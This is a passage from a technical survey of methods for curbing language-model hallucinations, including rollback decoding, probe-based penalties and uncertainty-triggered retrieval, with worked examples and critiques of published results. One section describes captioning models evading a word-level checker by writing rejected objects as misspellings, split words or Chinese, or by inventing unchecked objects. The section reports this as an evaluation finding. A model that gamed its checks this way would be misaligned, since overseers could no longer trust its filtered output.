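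Marking doubtful words without changing the text has worked less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw each word shaded by its token probability agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and their accuracy did not improve. Perhaps they took unshaded words as confirmed. People who saw a confidence score for each reasoning step clicked on sources less often (32% of questions against 56%).

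A smaller study, *PaperTrail* (2026), showed readers the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. Readers reported less trust in the model but did not rely on it significantly less. None of these experiments tested retractions in the middle of a long answer, so it is unknown whether readers remember the retraction or the false claim before it.

The wording of a hedge may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase did. Poelitz and colleagues say the same experiment found no gain in accuracy, so this evidence is uncertain. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models rarely hedged and used hedging words inconsistently. A system that adds hedges should therefore use a few fixed phrases, each tied to a range of calibrated probe scores,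 so that "probably" always means roughly the same risk.

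## Rolling back and resampling the flagged passage

When a system rolls back buffered text and has the model write it again, the reader sees neither the error nor a correction. This is less intrusive than a retraction, but it helps only if the second attempt is more accurate.

### Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding

Guo and colleagues call their version Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding, and they trained its probe to find good places to roll back. Each model answered questions from EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia. For every wrong answer, they cut the text off at each token and measured the probability that the model would continue with the correct answer. They labelled the token where this probability was highest 1 and earlier tokens 0, and ignored later tokens in training. They labelled every token in a correct answer 0.

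The system then works as follows:

1. The model always writes the most probable next token, and the probe, which reads every layer, scores it.
2. If any of the last ten tokens scores above 0.5, the system deletes those ten tokens.
3. From that point, the model generates five candidate continuations of 20 tokens each. It uses beam search, which develops several probable continuations side by side.
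4. The system ranks the candidates by probability and probe score, and keeps the best one.
5. It clears the stored scores and returns to step 1.

A rollback deletes 10 tokens and normally adds 20, so the text keeps growing and the system can't get stuck on one passage. But the algorithm has no rule for rejecting all five candidates, so if the probe flags every one, the system still keeps the highest-ranked candidate and moves on. *Token-Guard*, a related method, can prune and regenerate risky fragments repeatedly.

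The ranking formula is

f = Σ [log p(x) − α log z(x)], summed over the tokens x of a candidate

Here p is the token's probability, z is its probe score and α is 0.1. Since z is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the second term raises the total, and a lower z raises it more.

The table applies the formula to two continuations in the Fullers Bridge example, using invented numbers and only two tokens each.

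| Continuation | Probability | Log-probability | Probe scores | Added by the probe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New", "Zealand" | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | −1.02 | 0.40, 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.92 |
| "Australia", comma | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 | −1.31 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.53 | −0.78 |

The system chooses "Australia" even though it is less probable. If the model gave "Australia" a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.30, its total would be −1.19 and the system would write "New Zealand" again. The probe can therefore change the choice between names with similar probabilities, but not when one is much more probable, unless the scores differ over many tokens. If one candidate scored 0.05 on all 20 tokens and another scored 0.5, the difference would be 4.6, enough to outweigh a hundredfold difference in probability.

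The formula also questionably gives more weight to lowering the score of a token that already looks safe than to replacing an almost certain error with a doubtful claim. Lowering a token's score from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 0.16 to the total, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.50 adds only 0.07. Using α log(1 − z) as the second term would reverse this.

### Small gains in factual precision

Guo and colleagues used FActScore to measure factual precision on requests for biographies. The table includes Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its finished answer and rewrites it, and two reduced versions of their own method.

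| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 32.6 | 35.9 | 25.6 |
| Self-Refine | 32.9 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Full rollback method | 33.3 | 37.7 | 28.1 |
| Ranking by probability alone | 33.1 | 37.1 | 26.9 |
| Token-probability trigger instead of the probe | 31.2 | 36.4 | 25.1 |

The full method gains 0.7 to 2.5 points, which still leaves more than 60% of the claims unsupported. Guo and colleagues report no margins of error. They also don't report the number of claims, so some of the gain could come from the model making fewer of them.

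When candidates are ranked without probe scores, the method keeps two-thirds of its gain on Llama-3-8B and about half on Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the benefit therefore comes from going back and searching more widely rather than from choosing candidates with the probe. The paper doesn't test rollbacks at random places, which would show how much the timing matters.

The token-probability trigger fires when the second most probable token is more than 0.7 times as probable as the first. Two of the three models did worse with this trigger than with no intervention. A near tie often means only that two phrasings are equally good, so this trigger probably deletes a lot of sound text. However, Guo and colleagues tested only one threshold for it.

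Rollback adds much less overhead than rewriting the whole answer. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe's overhead was 5%, rising to 10% with five rollbacks and 20% with ten. Self-Refine, which rewrites the whole answer, took more than five times as long as ordinary generation.

### Why resampling can't supply a missing fact

All five candidates come from the model that made the mistake. If the right answer has a 20% chance of appearing in a single random sample, five independent samples will include it 67% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they will include it only 5% of the time. Beam search explores the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random, but it has the same limitation, because an answer to which the model assigns a very low probability won't reach the final five. Even when the right answer is among the five, the system must still rank it first.

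The results on short questions fit this. On EntityQuestions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 37.1%. For every 1,000 questions, that is a net gain of 5 right answers, compared with the 634 the model originally got wrong. The gain was small even though the probe was trained on another part of the same dataset. The 20% repair rate in the earlier threshold example looks optimistic for questions like these.

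The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Llama-2-7B's share of truthful answers rose from 36.9% to 56.3%, with almost no change in how informative the answers were. In one example, Llama-3-8B first credited Mozart with the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". After the rollback, it wrote that the melody was a French folk song. The model could evidently produce the correct answer but had assigned a higher probability to the popular mistake. Among newer models, truthfulness rose by only 2.7 points on Llama-3-8B and fell by 0.5 on Qwen2.5-7B.

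When the model lacks the fact, resampling can replace one invented answer with another. In another example, Llama-3-8B was asked what kind of work Joaquín Eufrasio Guzmán did and called him a Mexican-American artist. After the rollback, it called him a Mexican politician who governed the state of Sinaloa from 2011 to 2017. The new answer matches the expected answer, "politician", but its details are false, because Guzmán was a nineteenth-century president of El Salvador.

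Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on what the model knows, and suggest combining it with an external source of knowledge. A simple way to do this would be to roll back once and, if the probe flags all the new candidates, run a search, hedge the claim or omit it.

### Penalising risky words before the model writes them

*Look Before You Leap* tries to avoid the need for a rollback. Its method, DESCAPE, scores possible next words before the system chooses one.

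The score is based on how strongly a word depends on the layers that seem to recall facts. The researchers measured this by switching off the feed-forward blocks in seven neighbouring layers and recording how far the word's log-probability fell. The drop was close to zero for function words such as "the" and larger for names and numbers. Extremely large drops were more common for hallucinated words than for other words in the same answers. Measuring the drop directly requires running the model twice, so a small probe estimates it from the hidden state and the candidate word. The estimate is a drop in log-probability rather than a risk between 0 and 1, as an ordinary probe score would be, and training the probe requires no labels for true and false statements.

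DESCAPE then adjusts the word's log-probability:

score = log p − 0.5 × max(0, d − 3) + bonus

Here d is the estimated drop, and the bonus is 0.3 if d is at least 0.5 but less than 3. In one example, the question is which country in Northern Europe has the best scores in PISA, an international test of school pupils. The expected answer is Estonia, but the model gives Finland a higher probability. Suppose, with invented values, that d is 5 for "Finland" and 2 for "Estonia". "Finland" loses 1.0 and "Estonia" gains 0.3, so "Estonia" wins if it is at least 27% as probable as "Finland".

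The FActScore results differ sharply between models. (They aren't comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, since the prompts and grading differ.)

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 47.1 | 47.0 | 40.7 |
| Ordinary beam search | 44.9 | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| DESCAPE | 67.2 | 47.9 | 40.8 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, DESCAPE gains 20 points, far more than any gain from rollback. On the other two models it gains less than one point, and ordinary beam search does slightly better.

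The signal may not explain most of the large gain either. In a pilot with 100 samples on Llama-3.1-8B, DESCAPE's search scored 57.8 with the penalty and bonus switched off and 61.6 with both on, so the signal added about 4 points. The rest of the gain in the main test may come from other parts of the search, such as its length correction and stopping rule. The 100 samples may also have been easier than the full set, so the pilot is not conclusive.

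DESCAPE takes only 1.10 times the ordinary time per token on TruthfulQA, but in the pilot the time roughly doubled without the stopping rule. DESCAPE also made some answers longer. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average answer grew from 12 to 44 tokens, and the share that exactly matched the expected answer fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. The share that contained the expected answer anywhere in the text was almost unchanged, at 75.8% compared with 75.4%.

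Acting this early keeps the error out of the model's input, but the system has to judge a word before the claim is complete. DESCAPE also can't supply facts the model lacks. The researchers chose the seven layers using questions the model could already answer, and they note that the method does not distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to use existing knowledge.

### Repairing an earlier reasoning step

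*The Knowing-Saying Gap* tests rollback on arithmetic problems with two to four steps. The researchers inserted a wrong result into an earlier step, for example by multiplying the right value by ten, and let the model continue. A linear probe detected these altered problems with an AUC above 0.98 on every model tested. But among the altered problems, the probe could not predict which final answers would be wrong, with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53.

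When the probe fired, the system tried one of three responses:

- Add an instruction to check the work again.
- Delete the previous step and generate it again.
- Sample four versions of the current step and keep the one with the lowest probe score.

The table totals the results for 65 altered problems on Qwen2.5-3B. "Rescued" answers went from wrong to right, and "broken" answers went from right to wrong.

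| Response | Rescued | Broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to recheck | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| New version of the previous step | 21 | 16 | +7.7 points |
| Best of four versions | 4 | 1 | +4.6 points |

The recheck instruction had no effect. The paper's abstract states that the instruction made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones, but the detailed results show that it did neither.

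Regenerating the previous step had the largest net gain but also broke the most answers. It worked best when the inserted error was a wrong unit, rescuing 7 answers and breaking 1. When the error was a percentage taken from the wrong base, it rescued 2 and broke 4. Choosing among four versions was safer, and on Llama-3.1-8B it rescued 4 answers without breaking any, but it used roughly ten times as much compute for inference. With so few problems, chance could easily explain the net gain from either method.

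Repairing the inserted errors could also have raised accuracy only slightly. Without an inserted error, the models got only 23% to 31% of the final answers right, and the error lowered this by 4 to 8 points, so most failures had other causes. The probe fired on nearly all the altered problems before the system regenerated the previous step, and on only 32% to 39% afterward. Accuracy did not improve nearly as much, so the probe no longer firing is poor evidence that a repair worked.

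### Rollback in practice

A model stores vectors for every earlier token at each attention layer in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. When the system deletes ten tokens, it also removes their entries from the cache. Before generation resumes from the earlier point, the system has to restore the next-token probabilities there, either from a saved copy or by processing the last remaining token again. It also has to reset any running total or average in the trigger, or the deleted text could set off another alarm.

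Some newer models can't roll back just by shortening the cache, because their recurrent layers merge all earlier tokens into one state, and the latest tokens can't be subtracted from it. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) solves this for Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes recurrent and attention layers, by saving the recurrent state after each of the last 16 steps. In the paper's tests, restoring a saved state gave exactly the same continuation as before. Reprocessing the text from the start changed the continuation in 3 of 16 cases because of small numerical differences.

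To avoid getting the same text again, the system has to sample, search for alternatives or ban the rejected word or phrase. If the banned text has several tokens, the ban should block only the token that completes it. For example, banning "New Zealand" should stop "Zealand" from following "New" without blocking "New South Wales". In factual text, the ban should also end after the corrected passage, because "New Zealand" may be the right answer to something else later.

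Two systems that describe images use bans of this kind. The system in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* removes a doubtful object from the caption, bans its name and synonyms, and lets the model continue. Wang and Lai's system first returns to the rejected word and then, if the new attempt fails, to the start of the phrase. After five failures in a sentence, it ends or deletes the sentence. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full procedure left 9 invented objects in 100 captions, compared with 40 for a version that only ever went back one word. But the one-word version also kept more real objects, 232 compared with 211.

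A ban can lead to a long series of failed attempts, so these systems cap the number of rollbacks per caption. The cap is 40 in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*. At its more lenient threshold, only 13 of 4,500 captions reached the cap and about 85% needed no rollback, but the average time per caption was still 1.61 times that of ordinary generation. Wang and Lai allow 20 rollbacks, after which the next rejection usually deletes the sentence and ends the caption.

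Both systems removed many errors while losing little real content. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 7.8% to 4.4% on one benchmark, while coverage of real objects barely changed (51.0% to 50.8%). A trigger based only on confidence raised the share of invented objects to 8.5%. When Wang and Lai's system was set to reject 20% of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned, invented objects in 500 captions fell from 431 to 183, and real ones fell from 1,232 to 1,198.

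Captions are an easier case than biographies because the model can check the image again for evidence. When Wang and Lai asked their models separately whether each invented object was in the image, the models rejected 44% to 62% of them. The system can also remove an object from a caption without replacing it, whereas if it removes a birthplace from the answer to a question about one, it has to supply another.

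### Selecting text that fools the probe

A probe misses some errors, and each new attempt is another chance for an error to pass unflagged. Suppose a model gives the right date in 20% of its attempts, and the probe flags 70% of wrong dates and 10% of right ones. The system resamples until it gets a date that the probe doesn't flag. Out of every 100 attempts, 18 right dates and 24 wrong ones pass, so 57% of the dates the system accepts are wrong. If the model is right only 5% of the time, 86% of the accepted dates are wrong.

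Resampling still lowers the error rate in both cases, from 80% and 95%. But before the rollback, the system had a warning that the date was doubtful, and afterwards the probe flags none of the remaining errors. The probe's scores also lose their calibration, because the system selected the text for its low scores. Picking the lowest-scoring candidate from a larger set makes this worse if most of them are wrong, since one of the wrong ones is likely to score low by chance.

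Wang and Lai provide the clearest evidence that errors can slip past a checker this way. After their system rejected "bowl", LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote "bowel". Other rejected objects reappeared as misspellings such as "banannas" or as split words such as "hand bag". Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a rejected object in Chinese in 83 of 1,004 captions before Wang and Lai restricted the output after a rejection to English letters.

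To catch these variants, they added spelling rules and a large table of related words. In tests of 100 captions each, a rejected object reappeared in 0 to 3 captions with the table and 4 to 26 without it.

The model also switched to inventing objects that the system did not check. In 500 captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, invented objects on the official word list fell from 159 to none, but those outside the list rose from 153 to 210. Counting only listed objects would have missed this increase. When the researchers extended the check to about 21,000 nouns, the total number of invented objects fell from 312 to 9, but the captions lost 24% of their real objects.

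These failures come partly from the word bans, and a probe that reads hidden states may detect some misspellings or translations. But any system that keeps only text its checker accepts will favour errors the checker can't detect. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting each passage to one or two rollbacks and keeping a record of the original alarm. A second probe, trained on different data, could check the replacement. The two probes may still miss the same errors, so developers also need to check a sample of accepted replacements against outside sources.

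## Retrieval triggered by token probabilities

A search can supply a fact the model doesn't know, whereas resampling only lets it guess again. The standard method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches once with the user's question and adds the documents it finds to the model's input before the model starts to answer. One search is often enough for a simple question, but Su, Ai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the model may need more information as it writes. To answer "Why did the founder of Versus die?", a system has to find out who founded Versus before it can look up why that person died.

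Dynamic retrieval searches during generation, so a system must decide when to search and what to search for. It can search at the right moment with a useless query, or write a good query for a fact the model would have gotten right without searching. Many comparisons are between systems that differ in both decisions, so a higher score doesn't show which one improved.

### FLARE and the drafted sentence

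Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, an early system that uses token probabilities for both decisions. After a first search with the user's question, it works one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without new documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the draft.
3. Otherwise, the system searches, using the draft as the query but leaving out tokens with a probability below a second threshold, β. Alternatively, another model writes a question whose answer would be the doubtful phrase.
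4. The system places the new documents before the user's question, and the model writes the sentence again. These documents replace the earlier ones, so the input doesn't keep growing.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", although he attended the University of Delaware. Suppose the tokens have these invented probabilities:

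| Joe | Biden | attended | the | University | of | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

With both thresholds at 0.4, only "Pennsylvania" has a probability below them, so the system searches for "Joe Biden attended the University of". If the retrieved documents mention Delaware, the model can write the sentence correctly. Searching with the whole draft could have returned pages about the wrong university.

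The table shows results for GPT-3.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Exact match is the share of final answers that exactly match the expected answer.

| When to search | What to search for | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 28.2% |
| Once, at the start | The user's question | 39.4% |
| Every sentence | The previous sentence | 39.0% |
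| Every sentence | The draft of the next sentence | 48.8% |
| When the draft has a doubtful token | The draft without its doubtful tokens | 51.0% |

Most of the improvement over a single search comes from the choice of query. Searching at every sentence with the previous sentence as the query was no better than searching once, but using the draft of the next sentence instead added almost 10 points, bringing the score to 48.8%. The last 2.2 points may also come from the query, because FLARE scored 48.8% too when it left the doubtful tokens in the query. With at most 500 questions, a difference of 2.2 points could be chance.

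On this dataset, good timing mainly reduced the number of searches. Accuracy stopped rising once the system searched for about 60% of sentences. Timing mattered more on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. Accuracy there fell when the system searched for more than half of the sentences, probably because irrelevant documents disrupted otherwise sound reasoning. FLARE did not significantly improve results on two other datasets, one with very short replies and one with open-ended questions.

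### Which uncertain tokens matter

FLARE treats doubt about "attended" the same as doubt about "Pennsylvania". Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, instead give each token a score that also reflects its importance:

score = H × a × s

Each token's score is the product of three factors, H, a and s. H is the entropy of the output distribution at that token. a is the largest attention weight on the token from any later token, where an attention weight determines how much the model draws on an earlier token. s is 0 for stopwords such as "the" and "of", and 1 for all other words. The system searches when any token's score passes a threshold.

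Suppose "attended" has an entropy of 1.2 and a maximum attention weight of 0.1, while "Pennsylvania" has 1.4 and 0.5. Their scores are 0.12 and 0.70, so with a threshold of 0.6 only "Pennsylvania" triggers a search. The system deletes that token and everything after it, then resumes generating with the retrieved documents in its input. It can't decide as soon as the model writes "Pennsylvania", because the maximum attention weight depends on later tokens.

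To build the query, DRAGIN ranks the words before the flagged token by how much attention that token gave them, and keeps the top few in their original order. The result might be "Joe Biden attended University". The query can include a name from much earlier in the text, which a query based on the last sentence would miss.

Su and colleagues tested separately when to retrieve and what query to use. The timing test used IIRC, a set of reading questions that give incomplete information, and the query was always the last complete sentence. The query test used HotpotQA, always with DRAGIN's timing. The figures below are exact-match scores for Llama-2-13B.

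| Method | When to search (IIRC) | What to search for (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of tokens | 15.5% | 24.1% |
| Sentence by sentence | 17.1% | 25.5% |
| FLARE | 12.8% | 26.2% |
| DRAGIN | 18.7% | 31.4% |

FLARE's timing was the worst of the four, but its query was the second best. DRAGIN's timing was only 1.6 points better than searching after every sentence, though it was 9.3 points better on Vicuna-13B. Replacing BM25, a standard keyword search method, with a neural method lowered DRAGIN's HotpotQA score by 5 points, about as much as replacing its query with FLARE's.

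DRAD, by many of the same researchers, handles unimportant tokens more simply by testing only entities. In *Mitigating Entity-Level Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) use standard software to find names and other entities in the output. DRAD searches if an entity's probability is too low or its entropy is too high. The best version averaged the probabilities of the entity's tokens. The query is the words on both sides of the entity, without the entity itself. DRAD then deletes the text from the entity onward, and the model continues with the retrieved documents.

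This test uses only the output distribution, so it is a token-probability trigger rather than a streaming probe, although the paper calls it "real-time hallucination detection". On biographical passages written by GPT-3, restricting the test to entities raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.875 for the lowest token probability in the text to 0.893.

The savings in searches were much larger. On 2WikiMultihopQA, DRAD reached 39% exact match with 1.4 searches per question, while searching at every sentence reached 38% with 9.6. On Natural Questions it averaged about one search for every two questions and still beat a system that always searched once. The paper also reports a large lead over FLARE, but its version of FLARE could revise each sentence only once, which the researchers say lowered FLARE's score.

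### What token probabilities miss

As with "car" and "automobile" earlier, a low probability may reflect only a choice of wording. In the Biden example, a θ of 0.5 would make "attended" trigger a search even if the university were right. This may be one reason why FLARE isn't very selective. Jiang and colleagues usually got good results when it searched for 40% to 80% of sentences. Ignoring stopwords and testing only entities both help, but entities can also have several names, such as "the UN" and "the United Nations". *L-RAG* (Voloshyn, 2026) mentions semantic entropy as a remedy. This method groups answers by meaning before measuring uncertainty, but it requires sampling several answers, which would take a lot of computation if repeated at every sentence.

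Confident errors cause the opposite problem. If the model gave "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.95, FLARE would keep the false sentence. DRAD's developers acknowledge that their test works when the model lacks a fact but is less reliable when the model has learned a wrong one. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows DRAGIN making both kinds of error in one answer. It assigned low uncertainty to the name of the wrong film director, Mario Camerini, and high uncertainty to "II", which the model had copied from the question.

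Min and colleagues decide when to search by counting words in the model's training data instead of using the model's confidence. Their system extracts the pairs of entities that each sentence links and checks whether they ever appear close together in a collection of about 4 trillion tokens. If a pair never does, the system searches for the first entity and the claimed relation, then has the model rewrite the sentence. It also searches before the answer begins if the question's entities are rare in the data. On the OLMo-2 models, whose training data is public, the method scored 5 to 12 points higher on exact match than the best competing method. But it can miss a false claim about two names that often appear together, such as the earlier example of Barack Obama being born in Chicago.

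Token-probability triggers can also fire too late. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, had three experts review 100 of DRAGIN's answers. In 33%, the model had written something wrong before the search. Cutting the text at the flagged token doesn't remove earlier errors, so the model may try to fit the new documents to a false statement.

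### Watching how entropy changes

To search earlier, Li and colleagues look for sudden changes in entropy instead of high values. Their method, Entropy-Trend Constraint (ETC), first removes stopwords, then calculates two differences:

- First difference: ΔH(i) = H(i+1) − H(i), the change from one token to the next.
- Second difference: Δ²H(i) = H(i+2) − 2H(i+1) + H(i), the change in that change.

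If three tokens have entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the first differences are 0.1 and 0.6, and the second difference is 0.5. A trigger set at an entropy of 1.0 would not have fired yet, but ETC with a threshold of 0.5 or below could.

ETC ignores the sign of the second difference, so a sudden fall in entropy can also trigger a search. If the next entropy in the example is 0.2, the second difference is −1.3, larger in size than when uncertainty was rising. To limit such false alarms, ETC averages the two latest second differences, giving less weight to whichever is further from the average so far. In the example, the smoothed value is −0.4.

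ETC builds its queries the same way as DRAGIN, so comparing them mostly measures the effect of when they retrieve. The table gives Li and colleagues' average score over four datasets, which combines exact match, accuracy and a measure of word overlap.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search at the start | 0.271 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| DRAGIN | 0.307 | 0.320 | 0.355 |
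| ETC | 0.344 | 0.420 | 0.376 |

The individual scores printed for ETC on Llama-3-8B average 0.407, so one of them may be a misprint. ETC averaged 1.29 searches per question, compared with DRAGIN's 3.31. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Vicuna-13B's accuracy rose from 52.7% with DRAGIN to 68.9% with ETC.

The second difference contributes little. On Llama-2-7B, a version using only first differences averaged 0.341, almost the same as the full method's 0.344. Triggering retrieval on a change in entropy seems to matter more than the exact formula.

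Late searches became less common with ETC, but the experts still found them in 22% of its answers. DRAGIN searched 8.64 tokens later than ETC on average. The experts also judged 79% of ETC's searches redundant, compared with 95% of DRAGIN's. Li and colleagues define a redundant search as one where the model could have answered correctly without it. The 95% figure can't fit that definition, because their models answered fewer than 20% of the dataset's questions correctly without searching. The figures make more sense as the share of searches that did not improve the answer.

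### Deciding once, near the start

A system can avoid repeated interruptions by deciding once, early in the answer, whether to retrieve. In L-RAG, Voloshyn gives the model a short summary of the relevant document and averages the entropy over the first n tokens of the answer (the paper doesn't give n). If the average is above a threshold, the system retrieves the three passages most similar to the user's question and restarts the answer with both the summary and the passages. Entropy affects only the timing of retrieval, since the query is always the user's question.

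Voloshyn tested this on 500 SQuAD questions with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The last column, calculated from the other figures, compares L-RAG with always providing both the summary and the passages.

| Entropy threshold | Questions that trigger a search | Accuracy | Right answers lost per 100 searches skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 100% | 79.8% | – |
| 0.5 | 92% | 78.2% | 20 |
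| 1.0 | 74% | 76.0% | 15 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 71.6% | 18 |

The strictest threshold lost the most right answers per skipped search, though this is based on only 8 answers and could be chance. It would have lost the fewest if low entropy reliably identified questions that the summary could answer. Voloshyn mainly compares the results with those of a system that retrieves passages but has no summary. That system scored 77.8%, so the comparison makes skipping searches appear to lose fewer right answers.

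The result was weak because the entropy values for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Wrong answers averaged 2.20 and right ones 1.72, a statistically significant difference. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, entropy separates them with an AUC of only about 0.62.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, wait for a complete short answer and use its average negative log-probability per token. They also give a simple condition for when searching is worthwhile:

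P(finding the right passage) × P(answering correctly from it) > P(answering correctly without it)

If the first two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, a search helps only when the model has less than a 56% chance of being right without it. This rule is a simpler version of the earlier cost formula, without the penalty for searching.

The thresholds in their experiments are very strict. Even at the most lenient, 0.01, the model skips the search only if the geometric mean probability of the answer's tokens is at least 99%. Qwen2.5-7B therefore searched on 84% to 92% of questions, depending on the threshold. It averaged about 38% exact match over five datasets, 2 points more than a system that always searched using only the question.

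Much of that gain probably comes from the query. The system runs one search with the question and another with a passage that the model writes in response, then keeps the documents closest to both. Choosing when to search helped more when the model knew many of the answers. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-72B searched for 54% of questions and scored 67.2%, compared with 64.3% when it always searched.

### Forecasting the need for a search

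Even a well-timed search usually pauses generation. In *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang and Pei (2026) try to avoid this pause by starting the search before the result is needed. At each token, a small network estimates the chance that entropy will pass a threshold within the next ten tokens. If the chance is high, the search runs in the background while the model keeps generating text.

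This trigger uses more than token probabilities. The network combines statistics from the output distribution with hidden states, attention weights and value vectors (the information that attention passes between tokens) from layers about a third of the way up the model. It forecast high entropy with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for current entropy alone. A version limited to the output distribution also scored 0.66, so nearly all of the improvement came from the model's internal activity.

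A separate part of the system decides what to search for. It can wait up to five tokens for an unfinished phrase to become clearer, so that "The main cause of the" might become "The main cause of the 2008 financial crisis". It then checks whether documents from recent searches already cover the topic. If they don't, a 60-million-parameter language model writes the query. Waiting three or four tokens raised the relevance score of queries about facts from 0.65 to 0.86.

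On Llama-3.1-8B, the average time per answer fell from 9.2 to 5.2 seconds compared with a system that stops for every search. Exact match on HotpotQA was almost the same, at 68.7% and 69.2%. Searching early did more harm on questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, because the system had to write the second query before the first result arrived.

The forecasts were often wrong. About 39% of early searches were false alarms, although the system later used most of the documents they found. For 48% of HotpotQA questions, the model had to wait for at least one search, but these answers still took only 6.6 seconds on average.

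Zhang and Pei's network learned from cases where searching had improved the answer, but it used only points where entropy was high. It can therefore start a search before the model becomes uncertain, but it isn't designed to catch false statements the model makes confidently.

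## Retrieval triggered by internal states

Since 2024, several research groups have used hidden states to decide when a model should search. They hoped to catch confident errors, which token probabilities miss, and to avoid searches where only the wording is uncertain. Most of these methods make the decision once per question or once per reasoning step, and only a few make it in the middle of a text.

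### Reading a finished draft

*Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) has the model write a short rationale and an answer before deciding whether to search. The probe is a small network with one hidden layer, and its input is the model's hidden states averaged over all the tokens in the draft. On Gemma-2B, which has 18 layers, every second layer from the sixth upward has its own probe, and the system adds up the probes' outputs.

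The 26,060 training examples came from three question-answering datasets. The model answered each question with and without retrieved documents, and each answer was labeled right or wrong. Half the examples had right answers.

Each probe gives one score for searching and one for stopping. The system adds up each type of score across the probes and compares the difference between the two totals with a threshold (which has opposite signs in the paper's text and its algorithm). If the result favours searching, the system retrieves documents using the question and the draft as the query, and the model uses them to write a new draft. The probes then score that draft, and the loop continues until the result favours stopping or the system reaches a limit.

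The table shows averages over five datasets, with 500 questions from each. Accuracy is the more lenient of the two measures.

| Method | Gemma-2B exact match | Gemma-2B accuracy | Mistral-7B exact match | Mistral-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 19.0% | 29.2% | 17.6% | 24.4% |
| One search | 14.0% | 27.4% | 19.4% | 32.4% |
| FLARE | 11.8% | 21.3% | 18.8% | 29.9% |
| DRAGIN | 22.4% | 25.1% | 21.2% | 28.1% |
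| Probing-RAG | 22.8% | 35.8% | 23.0% | 34.7% |

Probing-RAG scores highest on both measures, but on Gemma-2B it beats DRAGIN by only 0.4 points in exact match. It also searches about half as often as earlier methods, which probably explains some of its advantage on Gemma-2B, since searching once for every question lowered the scores. It gives one score per draft, so it suits short answers better than biographies.

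### Comparing sampled continuations

*SEAKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden states without training a probe. Before each reasoning step, it samples 20 continuations from the model and takes the middle-layer hidden state of each one's final token. These 20 vectors should be similar if the model has the information it needs to continue.

To measure the disagreement, the system puts the dot product of every pair of vectors in a table, called a Gram matrix, and calculates its determinant. For two vectors of length 1, the determinant is

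1 − c²

where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Identical vectors give 0, and vectors with a cosine of 0.5 give 0.75. Comparing hidden states should make the measure less sensitive to wording, so that samples with "car" and "automobile" count as agreeing. But if the model makes the same confident mistake in all 20 samples, they agree too, and the system does not search.

Yao and colleagues tuned the threshold on a sample of Natural Questions and kept it for the other datasets. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system retrieves three passages, measures the disagreement again with each one, and keeps the passage that gives the lowest score. A step that leads to a search therefore takes at least 80 samples. At the end, the system produces two answers, one from its reasoning steps and one from the collected passages, and keeps the one with less disagreement.

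With Llama-2-7B, the method scored 30.2% exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 22.4% for DRAGIN. It led by 4.2 points on HotpotQA but only 0.4 on IIRC and TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues found that choosing passages and answers this way helped more than the decision to search, so these results are weak evidence for the trigger.

### Following a confidence direction through the text

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CTRLA*, monitored the text token by token. They gave Mistral-7B the same statements twice, telling it to pretend to be a confident person the first time and an unconfident person the second. They subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first and took the main direction of the differences at each layer. This required confident and unconfident statements written by GPT-4, but no hallucination labels.

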